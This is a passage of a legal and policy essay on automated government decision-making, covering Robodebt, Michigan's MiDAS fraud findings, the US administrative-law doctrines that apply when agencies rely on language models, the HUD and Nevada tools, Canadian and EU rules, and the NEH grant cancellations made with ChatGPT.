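Claimants received about $112 million in a 2021 settlement. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that their lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved this in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

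The commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. A bill that would do much of this reached Parliament on September 7, 2026. OPAX, a site that tracks Parliament, lists the main provisions in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, explain automated decisions to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, would be able to audit them. The sponsor is an independent member, so the bill may not pass.

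Laws of this kind may not cover language models that assist an official. Carney's study of the reforms deliberately excludes software that helps a person decide without effectively replacing them. If a statute made the same exclusion, an agency could argue that it doesn't cover a tool like Nevada's, because a referee signs every ruling. Carney concludes that the reforms since Robodebt restored good ways to correct individual errors but did much less to prevent errors that affect everyone.

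### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment claims. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), when information about a claim conflicted, MiDAS could stop payments, open an issue that established an overpayment and any fraud penalty, and send the claimant a questionnaire. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it also decided many fraud cases without staff involvement.

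Much of the conflicting information came from averaging. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that looks like $500 a week, even in the weeks when the person claimed to have no work. The mismatch doesn't show that the person worked in those weeks, let alone that they lied.

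Michigan's unemployment software flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrongly flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The reviewed cases were apparently those the computer had decided alone, since the agency reviewed more than 20,000 of those in 2016. The state auditor had reported a similar figure earlier that year, which Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives as a 92% error rate. That figure comes from appeals, only 8% of which confirmed the fraud. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the review is better evidence.

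The agency next turned to about 28,000 cases that had involved staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Averaged quarterly wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals. If those cases had no other problems, the reversal rate without averaging would have been about 13%.

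So cases with staff involvement went wrong about half as often, but staff mostly failed to catch the averaging error, probably because averaging was the agency's accepted practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. (A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers didn't do.)

The agency owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases in this group and had paid out $722,093 by then. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages if it had taken their money without a fair hearing. The agency agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

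### How a wrong reading stays in force

A benefits decision has the force of law, so it stands until somebody sets it aside, even if the agency misread the statute, and most people never try to challenge it. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond to the department, and under the scheme a person who didn't respond could end up with a debt. The Canberra Times reports that the royal commission counted 431 tribunal cases that rejected debts based on averaged income and 114 that accepted them. Together, that is about one ruling for every 800 people with an unlawful debt.

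A decision may be wrong even if nobody appeals it. In Michigan, fraud findings failed about as often in the general review as they did on appeal, so people who didn't appeal were probably wronged at much the same rate as those who did. The auditor found that the agency's notices in 2014 were inadequate and kept some people from appealing on time.

An agency can also lose individual cases without changing its rule. The Australian tribunal heard first appeals in private and didn't publish the decisions. If the department had appealed against a loss, the next ruling would have been public, but it accepted its losses, corrected those people's debts and kept averaging everyone else's income. The commission found that the 114 rulings in the department's favour hadn't considered the relevant provisions. Even if they had, conflicting rulings were a good reason to ask a higher body for an answer.

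Collecting money early also makes errors harder to correct, because people who have already paid must spend more time and effort to get their money back. The Australian government recovered money from 88% of the people it had unlawfully billed, partly by taking it from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The commission recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while a person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection.

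Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, as one reason why people who recognised Robodebt's flaws didn't challenge its results. But some staff did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had spotted an error, raised concerns with supervisors in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. The commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns, a problem that better training in spotting errors would not have fixed.

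In early 2017 the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but the calculation was still unlawful. A reviewer who checks whether a decision follows the agency's rule can't catch a mistake in the rule itself.

Outside oversight also failed, and helped to protect the error. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services obtained new advice that averaging was lawful as a last resort, and at first withheld the 2014 advice. It later handed over both pieces of advice, but falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the process. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

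### How far the comparison with language models holds

Most of these failures have little to do with the type of software. Officials launched Robodebt despite correct legal advice and damning test results, and they would probably have ignored the same warnings about a language model. Automation mattered mainly because of scale. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* describes an effort to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. A language model could spread a misreading of the law just as quickly, including to decisions too varied for fixed code to handle.

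A language model's errors would be less consistent than Robodebt's. The commission described Robodebt as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The same earnings record always gave the same answer, and anyone who saw the formula could find the flaw by working through it by hand. Suppose a model reviewing skippers' licences leaves out the Charter Boats Act's five-year exception in 30% of the relevant files. A tester who tries three of those files has about a one in three chance of seeing no error. If fixed code ignored the exception, any one of those files would reveal the problem.

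Variation also makes a shared cause harder to prove. The tribunal's 431 rulings all rejected the same method, and lawyers could build a class action around it. The settlement can sort people into categories by how the department calculated their debts and how much it recovered. A model might omit the exception in one skipper's letter, get the date of the conviction wrong in another's, and invent an extra condition in a third's. Each error would look isolated, and an agency could correct all three on appeal and honestly believe its system was sound. It would have to reread the files to find everyone affected.

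Language models also differ from earlier systems because they can give plausible reasons for their errors. A person who received a Robodebt notice could at least see that the income figure was wrong. A model could argue in good prose that section 1068-G8 permits averaging, which is the mistake officials made in 2014. If an official asked, it could also write the kind of advice that Social Services obtained in 2017.

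This contrast has limits. Some models give almost the same answer every time, so a misreading could be as uniform as Robodebt's. When answers do vary, two skippers with identical records can discover an error by comparing their letters. Australians could inspect Robodebt's formula, but this helped them less than one might expect, because the scheme ran for almost three years after public criticism began in December 2016.

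The recommendations on appeals and debt collection apply to language models almost unchanged. An agency that uses a model should stop collecting disputed debts, and a senior official should read every ruling against the agency and check whether the same mistake affects other people. This check matters more with a model than with earlier systems because the connection between two errors is less obvious.

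The recommendation to publish "business rules and algorithms" only partly applies to language models. A published prompt would show whether an agency had asked the wrong legal question, as HUD may have done in its column heading. But nobody can tell from a prompt what the model will decide in a particular case. An agency would also need to publish error rates from tests on real files and, as suggested for Nevada, keep records that let an appellant trace an error.

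Human review needs the biggest change. In Michigan and in Robodebt's manual step, staff checked cases against an existing interpretation of the law without reviewing the interpretation itself. Before an agency uses a model on thousands of files, a lawyer who doesn't report to the people promising the savings should decide in writing what the statute means and have the power to stop the launch.

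## What administrative law requires when an agency relies on a model

A US court reviewing a rule or decision produced with a model's help will mostly apply decades-old doctrines from cases about stockyard fees, seat belts and utility shares. These doctrines set requirements for the agency's reasons, its reading of the statute and its procedure, but rarely restrict the tools its staff may use. The legal arguments therefore mostly depend on what officials did with the model's output.

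### Reasons for making a rule, and for repealing one

In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration repealed a rule that required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of them, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might do little for safety.

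This repeal led to the main precedent on reasoned decision-making, the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). The agency still believed that airbags worked, but "not one sentence of its rulemaking statement" discussed requiring them in every car. All nine justices found the failure to consider that option arbitrary.

Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to be a product of expertise. The Court rejected carmakers' argument that repealing a rule should be as easy to defend as never making one, because a repeal reverses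 the agency's earlier judgement about the best policy.

This matters for a tool like HUD's, which recommended deleting sections that no statute required. The argument against a repeal that rests only on such a finding is short:

1. An agency that repeals a rule must consider the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts to its choice.
2. The finding that no statute requires the rule is no evidence of what the rule achieves or costs.
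3. An agency that repeals the rule on that finding alone has not given an adequate reason.

A defender of the repeal could reply that voters elected a president who wants fewer rules. Pierce (2026) notes that four justices in *State Farm* had some sympathy with this argument. In a partial dissent, Justice Rehnquist called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules. The Court later made policy changes easier to defend in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), which concerned a stricter policy on indecent broadcasts. An agency doesn't have to prove that its new policy is better, but it must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons. It may also have to address earlier factual findings or people's reliance on the old policy.

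These points make the first premise easy to satisfy, but it still applies. Somebody has to look at costs and benefits to reappraise them, and even Rehnquist agreed that the agency had to explain why it dropped the airbag option. For the first-aid rule under the hypothetical Charter Boats Act, a page comparing the cost of the course with the injuries it might prevent would probably be enough. If the agency's complaint was that online courses don't work, it would also have to explain why it didn't require classroom courses instead.

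Models' typical errors also correspond fairly well to the failures that *State Farm* treats as arbitrary. An invented study can leave an agency with an explanation that its evidence contradicts, and if the system never read a document, the agency may miss an important aspect of the problem. But the APA requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm, so a wrong citation in a paragraph that didn't affect the outcome should not invalidate a whole rule. The Court will also uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can follow the agency's reasoning.

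### Why better reasons can't come later

Between November 1937 and June 1940, a utility company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their successive plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that let the managers recover only what they had paid for those shares, plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but said that principles of fairness the courts had already established barred such purchases.

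In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the principles the Commission had relied on did not support its order. The Commission's lawyers offered a better argument, based on its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The Court refused to consider it and judged the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

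Stack (2007) argues that this rule reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers, because it makes the validity of a decision depend on the agency's own justification. If an official signs a thin explanation from a model and someone sues, the government's lawyers can't replace it with a stronger one, even if another prompt would produce it quickly.

The weakness of the *Chenery* rule is that the agency can usually reissue its decision with new reasons. Justice Black complained in dissent that the Court was only requiring the Commission "to use more words". The Commission did reissue the order with reasons based on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Writing new reasons used to take months of staff work, which gave agencies some incentive to think carefully the first time. A model can write them with almost no staff time, so the rule's power to make agencies think carefully now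 depends more on whether an official has to consider the new reasons before signing them.

### Whether an official actually decided

Ascher's most far-reaching legal argument concerns an agency that merely proofreads a model's output. It applies even when the text is good:

1. The law gives a decision to particular officials, who must consider the relevant factors themselves or through their staff.
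2. Considering a factor means examining the reasons well enough to be able to reject them.
3. If everyone in the agency adopts the model's text without examining it, nobody has considered the factors.
4. The agency has therefore failed in its duty, even if the text discusses every factor.

The best support for the first premise is *Morgan v. United States* (1936), part of a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The market agencies there alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their fees without reading or hearing any of the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled that this, if true, would make his order invalid, because "The one who decides must hear." The Secretary had declared in the order that he gave the record "careful consideration", but the Court would not treat this as conclusive. It did allow assistants to gather, sift and analyse evidence.

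The main objection comes from the same dispute. When the case returned, a lower court let the market agencies question the Secretary about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court held that this questioning was improper. Judges don't have to testify about how carefully they read a file, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect. So a challenger normally can't ask whether the person who signed a rule had read it. Staff have always drafted rules, and no cabinet secretary reads a 900-page document in full.

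Courts make exceptions, however, as the Second Circuit did in *KFC National Management Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974). A panel of three Board members had refused to review a disputed union election, but only one member had taken part in person. Staff assistants cast the other two votes under general authorisations, and there was no sign that either of those members had considered the case. The court refused to enforce the Board's order to bargain with the union. It drew from the *Morgan* cases the principle that "those legally responsible for a decision must in fact make it", although how they do so is largely up to them. The comment *Decision-Making Responsibility* (1974) noted that courts had previously been reluctant to fault this kind of delegation.

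The *KFC* ruling helps someone challenging a model's work, because the assistants in that case were at least people who could weigh an argument. But the ruling relied partly on a statute that required a quorum of Board members, and on Congress's particular distrust of the Board's staff. *Morgan* concerned a statute that promised a "full hearing". Ordinary rulemaking has none of these features, so a court could accept the principle behind both rulings and still let an agency head rely heavily on others.

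When an official signs a long rule, an economist has usually checked the costs and a lawyer has checked the statute, and the official adopts their judgement. If they too passed along a model's text without reading it, nobody in the agency has made a judgement for the official to adopt. This seems the best answer to the point about staff drafting, and it limits the argument to fairly extreme cases. The argument would have little force against an agency whose lawyers checked each legal conclusion.

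The harder problem is proof, because an agency is unlikely to admit that nobody read a draft. The Second Circuit said that once a challenger has made an initial showing of impropriety, courts will look into a decision to ensure that it was "informed, unbiased, and personal", but the Board in that case admitted most of the facts. Other challengers might point to invented citations, timestamps showing that there were only minutes to check the draft, or remarks like those reported from the Department of Transportation about rules that need only be "good enough".

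In 2019 the Supreme Court also rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because evidence suggested that the department had contrived it. A model makes contrived reasons easier to produce, though lawyers have long justified choices their superiors had already made. In February 2026, Ascher called the argument against rubber-stamping reasonable but untested.

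### Whose reading of the statute counts

An official's judgement carries less weight on questions of law. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), courts decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, so an agency can't earn deference by pointing out that a model agreed with it. The ruling also applies to repeals, so an agency that now says its old rule exceeded the statute has to persuade the court of that.

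Bolinder (2026) warns judges against two mistakes after *Loper Bright*. They might let the more lenient *State Farm* test influence how they interpret a statute, which would in effect restore the old deference, or they might review policy too strictly once the legal question is settled. This distinction between law and policy helps sort DOGE's nine criteria. A court would decide for itself whether a housing rule exceeds the statute, but would give the agency considerable room to decide whether the rule costs too much.

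Some statutes leave a choice to the agency, for instance by letting it set "licence conditions that protect passengers". In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that for such statutes judges should identify the limits of the agency's power and check that it made a reasoned decision within them. If an agency uses a model to find one correct meaning of "protect passengers", the output could overlook that Congress gave the choice to the agency.

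An agency's interpretation can still carry some weight if it is persuasive. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court said that the weight depends on "the thoroughness evident in its consideration", the quality of its reasoning and its consistency with earlier and later statements. The Court added in *Loper Bright* that long-standing interpretations from around the time Congress passed the statute can be especially useful.

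A judge can adopt a sound legal argument on its merits even if a model wrote it. But thoroughness concerns how the agency worked as well as the text it produced. An agency shows some care if it records a search of the whole US Code, the competing readings and the reasons why its lawyers rejected one of them, even if a model did the searching. Asking a model one leading question and pasting in the answer does not show that care. If the answer also abandons a reading the agency has held for forty years, the agency's interpretation will do badly on consistency too.

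### When the agency wrongly thinks it has no choice

A repeal can fail because the agency misunderstood how much discretion it had, even if it had good policy reasons available. Kenneth Prill, a truck driver, lost his job after he complained about faulty brakes and asked Tennessee officials to inspect his vehicle. A manager told him that "we can't have you calling the cops like this all the time". Federal law protects "concerted activities" by employees, and the National Labor Relations Board had previously treated some individual complaints as concerted. In Prill's case, the Board adopted a narrower test, under which he had acted alone and had no protection.

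The National Labor Relations Board said that its narrower test was "mandated by the statute itself". In *Kenneth P. Prill v. National Labor Relations Board* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. found that the statute did not require it. The court sent the case back without deciding which test was correct, because the Board had never used the discretion Congress gave it. The court relied on *Chenery*, in which the Supreme Court had said that an order based on a legal conclusion "may not stand if the agency has misconceived the law".

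The same logic applies to regulations. The court quoted an earlier opinion in which Judge Robert Bork wrote that a regulation is invalid if the agency wrongly assumed it was carrying out Congress's judgement instead of its own, even if the agency could have chosen to adopt the same regulation. Bork allowed an exception for mistakes that clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. He dissented in Prill's case, partly because, on his reading of the Board's opinion, the Board had not felt bound to adopt the new test.

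The Supreme Court dealt with a related mistake in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children from being deported and let them work. The Attorney General had advised that the programme was unlawful, and the acting secretary treated this as settling the matter. But the legal reasoning covered only benefits such as work permits. The department had not considered ending those benefits while keeping the protection from deportation, or how people had relied on the programme. The Court therefore set the decision aside, without ruling on whether DACA was lawful, and gave no weight to most of a later secretary's fuller explanation.

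The combined effect on a repeal depends on what the statute really says:

| What the Act does with the first-aid rule | Agency repeals it because it thinks the Act forbids it | Agency repeals it as a policy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Requires it | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Authorises it | Likely to fail, since the agency never used its discretion | Lawful with adequate reasons and procedure |
| Forbids it | Likely to stand, since the agency had no choice | Likely to stand, for the same reason |

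The middle row is the most troubling for a tool that gives the same "no" for authorised rules and forbidden ones. If the tool labels an authorised rule as one that "lacks a statutory basis" and an official then writes that the agency must repeal it, the official has repeated the Board's mistake in *Prill*. An agency can reduce this risk by stating that it would repeal the rule on policy grounds even if the statute allowed it. Courts often accept such alternative grounds, but the policy reasons must be real and satisfy *State Farm*.

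Under *Regents*, even if a model correctly finds that one paragraph of a section exceeds the statute, the agency should still consider keeping the rest. HUD's tool did at least have an option for deleting part of a section.

The remedy may not change the outcome for the losing side. When the Board reconsidered Prill's case, it chose the same test as a matter of discretion, and the appeals court upheld that choice in 1987. But a second decision gives people another chance to object, and an agency that has to weigh the policy honestly may change its mind.

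### Answering comments

Repealing a rule usually requires a comment period, and in 2015 the Supreme Court repeated that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". According to the Conference Board's *Can DOGE Use AI for Deregulation?* (2025), a court is most likely to accept AI as an internal aid for finding rules to review, and using it to remove fake comments also carries little risk. In a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, the Federal Communications Commission set aside 7.5 million comments that it traced to a single fake-email generator.

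Using a model to decide which of the remaining comments are significant is riskier. The Conference Board argues that a court could require the agency to explain how the tool made that selection, including the prompts used, and that the agency probably couldn't do so fully. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, raises a similar concern in the Bloomberg report described earlier. He says it is generally not possible to understand how current systems reach their conclusions, while the law requires reasoned decisions.

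Courts look at whether the final rule answers a comment. They don't ask how an official's brain picked out the important sentence in a letter, which nobody can fully explain, so the objection that nobody can fully explain a model's sorting is weaker than it seems. Someone who wrote that a first-aid course had saved three lives can check whether the agency responded. If it did, and a responsible official understood and accepted the response, it is hard to see why the first sorting should matter. If it didn't, the agency can't excuse the omission by saying that the software misfiled the comment.

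The tool's opacity matters more when an agency relies on the tool to defend its failure to respond to a comment. Saying that the system classed the comment as insignificant does not justify the omission. An official would have to explain why the comment could not have changed the rule. If the official first does so in court, the explanation comes too late under *Chenery*, which limits courts to the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

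### Skipping the comments

An agency can skip public comment if it has good cause to find it "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". President Trump has encouraged agencies to use this exception for repeals. Executive Order 14219, of February 2025, gave agencies 60 days to list rules in seven classes, including unconstitutional rules, rules not based on the best reading of a statute, and rules whose costs outweigh their benefits. It also directed them to give low priority to enforcing rules that go beyond the statute. A finding that a rule is unlawful could therefore affect the public before any repeal.

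A follow-up memorandum in April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, told agencies to start with rules that conflict with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*. It argues that agencies can skip public comments because keeping a plainly unlawful rule is against the public interest, and because comments are unnecessary when the law requires the repeal anyway.

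The argument is valid if the rule is unlawful, since no comment could give the agency a power it lacks. But the agency is using its own legal conclusion to skip public comment, where people could show that the conclusion is wrong. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, partly for this reason. The memorandum refers to "facially unlawful" rules, whose defect should be apparent from the text. *Loper Bright* rarely makes a rule so obviously unlawful, because it changed how courts read statutes and did not itself strike down other rules.

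The argument for skipping comments is even weaker when an agency relies on a model. If staff notice a conflict only after software compares a section with several statutes, lawyers may well disagree about whether the conflict exists. Commenters could also correct mistakes like the false alarms a HUD employee described, in which the tool wrongly flagged a regulation as going beyond the statute. If the statute allows the rule but doesn't require it, the repeal is a policy choice and the argument doesn't apply.

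An agency with a sound claim of good cause for skipping notice and comment can still ask the public for its views. In December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended ways to keep the public involved when agencies skip that procedure, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toward a More Accessible and Accountable Administrative State* (2025). An agency could publish the repeal with a delayed effective date, the legal analysis behind it and an invitation to object, which would add a few weeks to the process.

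### Handing the decision to outsiders

Courts presume that an agency head may delegate work to the agency's own staff, but not to outsiders. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down an arrangement that let state commissions make some decisions about access to telephone networks. The judges reasoned that delegating to outsiders blurs responsibility and that outsiders may not share the agency's aims. An agency may still get facts and advice from outsiders.

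Someone challenging an unexamined rule might argue that the agency has handed its decision to the company that built the model. One reply is that a model is a tool, like a spreadsheet, and Google doesn't choose housing policy by supplying Gemini. But the comparison is limited, because an agency can use a model to choose between two readings of a statute, which it can't do with a spreadsheet.

A more concrete concern is that DOGE wrote the prompts for HUD's tool, including the criteria for faulting a regulation, and planned to review the changes that HUD's staff suggested. Congress gave powers over housing to HUD. If HUD's officials weighed each recommendation, DOGE was giving advice, which is lawful. If they accepted recommendations they had no time to examine, DOGE came closer to making the decisions itself. A court would probably want evidence about particular rules before it accepted this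 argument, and the president's authority to direct agencies would complicate it.

### Prompts and drafts in the administrative record

A court reviews a rule on the administrative record, the material that was before the agency when it decided. Whether prompts and outputs belong in it is unsettled. The older cases suggest that the answer depends on how staff used the model:

| Use of the model | Closest older comparison | Likely treatment |
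|---|---|---|
| Suggesting rules to look at | An internal memo | Usually outside the record |
| Drafting text that officials then revise | A junior lawyer's draft | Usually outside the record |
| Counting supporters and opponents, if the agency cites the count | A survey | In the record, with its method |
| Estimating costs that the agency relies on | A computer simulation | In the record, with data and assumptions |

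Courts leave drafts and staff advice out of the administrative record so that officials can speak frankly, and the *KFC* judges listed both among the things that challengers normally can't obtain. Courts treat technical evidence differently. Ascher notes that an agency must give "a full analytical defense" of any model it uses to inform a rule, and quotes a 1981 case about simulations of power-plant pollution, in which the judges insisted that responsibility for policy remains "with the agency rather than the computer". The judges also wanted agencies to publish the assumptions and data behind a simulation so that people could comment on them.

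A language model's output can be both a draft and evidence. Suppose a model writes that a first-aid course costs skippers $300 each, and an official leaves the figure in the proposed rule. The agency is now relying on that figure as evidence, so it should have a source that people can check, and the model's own estimate is unlikely to be enough.

There is also a good argument for disclosing standing prompts. Unlike a quick request to shorten a paragraph, more than 8,000 words of instructions on how to judge every rule in a department are closer to a staff manual than to a conversation with a colleague. Federal law already requires agencies to publish manuals and instructions to staff that affect the public. An agency might answer that the prompts only shape preliminary advice, but that answer gets weaker the more often officials follow the advice.

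Regardless of what a court would order, an agency has its own reasons to keep these materials. If a challenger makes the initial showing that the *KFC* judges described, the agency's best defence is a draft that a lawyer has extensively corrected.

### A benefits denial drafted by a model

People who lose benefits can rely on the Constitution as well as on statutes. The government may not take away "property" without due process, and property includes benefits that a statute entitles someone to receive. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection, though many lower courts think they do. Federal law separately requires states to offer anyone whose unemployment claim they deny a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal.

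In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits on the basis of a written file. The Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing before the benefits stopped, mainly because medical reports are fairly reliable and he could get a full hearing later, with back payment if he won.

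A claimant in a programme like Nevada's has a strong private interest, because unemployment benefits replace wages. That interest is arguably somewhat weaker than in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments to people with almost nothing else.

The model matters to the second factor. Suppose a state issues 1,000 denials drafted by a model, and 50 are still wrong after the referees' review. If each wrong denial costs the claimant $4,000, the state wrongly withholds $200,000. Having a second official spend half an hour checking each denial, at $60 an hour, would cost $30,000. If this caught half of the errors, claimants would recover $100,000. But if only two of the 1,000 denials were wrong, the same $30,000 check would recover only $4,000, and a court would probably not require it.

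Judges don't treat the factors as an equation, but the example shows why a claimant needs error rates. The Court said in *Mathews* that what matters is the risk of error in the general run of cases, not in rare exceptions. It also recognized that the reversal rate depends heavily on which decisions are counted. Of the disability decisions that people appealed to a hearing, 58.6% were reversed, but reversals made up only 3.3% of all decisions. Nevada has published neither rate for its tool, so it would be hard for a claimant to prove that the risk of error is high or for the state to prove that it is low.

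Nevada would answer that its claimants already get what Eldridge wanted, a hearing in front of a person. This is a strong reply, and it also addresses *Morgan*, because the referee who signs the ruling has heard the evidence. But the hearing comes too early to correct the tool's mistakes. Eldridge could rely on a later hearing to correct mistakes made in the paper review. Nevada's referees use the tool after the hearing, when they turn the evidence into findings, and a reviewing court will mostly accept those findings.

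A detailed notice is easier to justify than a second review because it costs the agency less. In *Goldberg*, the Court required "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" for ending payments. A letter that refuses benefits "under section 12" would be little help to the claimant who quit because of a dangerous machine. A usable letter would say that the law denies benefits to people who leave work without good cause, and that the referee considered the claimant's testimony and the employer's letter and found no evidence of danger. The claimant could then see that the safety inspector's report was missing from the evidence considered. The letter should also state any exception the agency considered.

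No settled rule requires the letter to mention the model, and the state could fairly argue that it has never told claimants which clerk prepared a draft. If a court would require only one disclosure, the list of evidence seems more valuable than the mention of AI, because it helps the claimant whether a person or the model made the mistake.

*Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court's second decision in a stockyard dispute, gives claimants some further support. The Court insisted on "the rudimentary requirements of fair play" in proceedings that resemble a trial. The Secretary of Agriculture had adopted findings prepared by the government's own side, and the market agencies had had no proper chance to answer them. The comparison is loose because a model is not a prosecutor. It fits better if the prompt or the database of past appeals favours the state, because the claimant then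 faces an argument nobody has shown them.

### Canada and the European Union

Canadian courts put even more weight on the agency's written reasons. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, relying on an analyst's report about an exception for children of foreign governments' representatives. The Supreme Court of Canada treated the report as the official's reasons and found them unreasonable, because the analyst had not addressed important signs that the exception was narrower than the analyst's reading. Canadian courts usually ask whether an agency's reading of a statute is reasonable instead of choosing the best reading themselves, so a model's omissions could matter more there than in the US. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers systems that only assist an official. Departments must assess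 a system's impact before using it, tell people about it and explain the resulting decisions. For systems in the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions that include authorisation by national law. An official's signature alone may not exempt a decision from this rule. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score was an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The duties cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and people affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role. They were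 due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendments known as the digital omnibus postpone them to December 2, 2027. The Act does not list drafting regulations as a high-risk use.

### Whether existing law is enough

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that US agencies could use machine learning within existing legal limits on delegation, due process and transparency, provided that officials set its goals and remained in control. They were writing about algorithms that predict a defined outcome, such as which factory is likely to break a safety rule. A language model that also writes the justification for a decision is a harder case, because its text can look like evidence of the human control their argument assumes.

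Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) proposed new duties. Among other things, automated systems would have to keep audit trails showing the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers would have to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's answer. The proposals responded to earlier benefits systems, but they fit Nevada's referees well. Green's proposal, described earlier, would go further by requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts a tool.

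Existing doctrine seems adequate when the published text gives bad reasons or misreads a statute, because a court can compare the text with the statute no matter who wrote it. The doctrine is much less adequate when nobody examined the decision, because the *Morgan* rule keeps challengers from asking officials how they reached it, and a fluent draft offers little evidence that review was missing. Requiring agencies to save the prompt, the output and the officials' changes would help, and judges would not have to question officials about their thinking.

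Officials under a duty to keep such a log might avoid useful tools or do the real work in unrecorded conversations, and a log can't show how carefully someone read a paragraph they left unchanged. Agencies could limit the duty to text that states a legal conclusion, makes a factual finding or responds to a comment, and exempt ordinary editing.

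## Court rulings and disputes over records

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives in the US, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two officials from DOGE had used ChatGPT to find reasons for many of the cancellations. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful.

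The grant holders' lawyers obtained the prompt, the model's answers, internal emails and sworn testimony, so the opinion gives a much fuller account of how officials used a model than the papers HUD released do. But the officials in this case used ChatGPT to sort project descriptions under presidential orders, not to interpret a statute.

### The question put to ChatGPT

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) took over the review. Fox looked for more grants to cancel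 among those that staff had rated "not applicable".

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told the model to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly, in less than 120 characters (about 20 words). Fox didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. These are some of the projects for which ChatGPT answered "Yes":

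| Project | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre of Black people during Reconstruction | It explores an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
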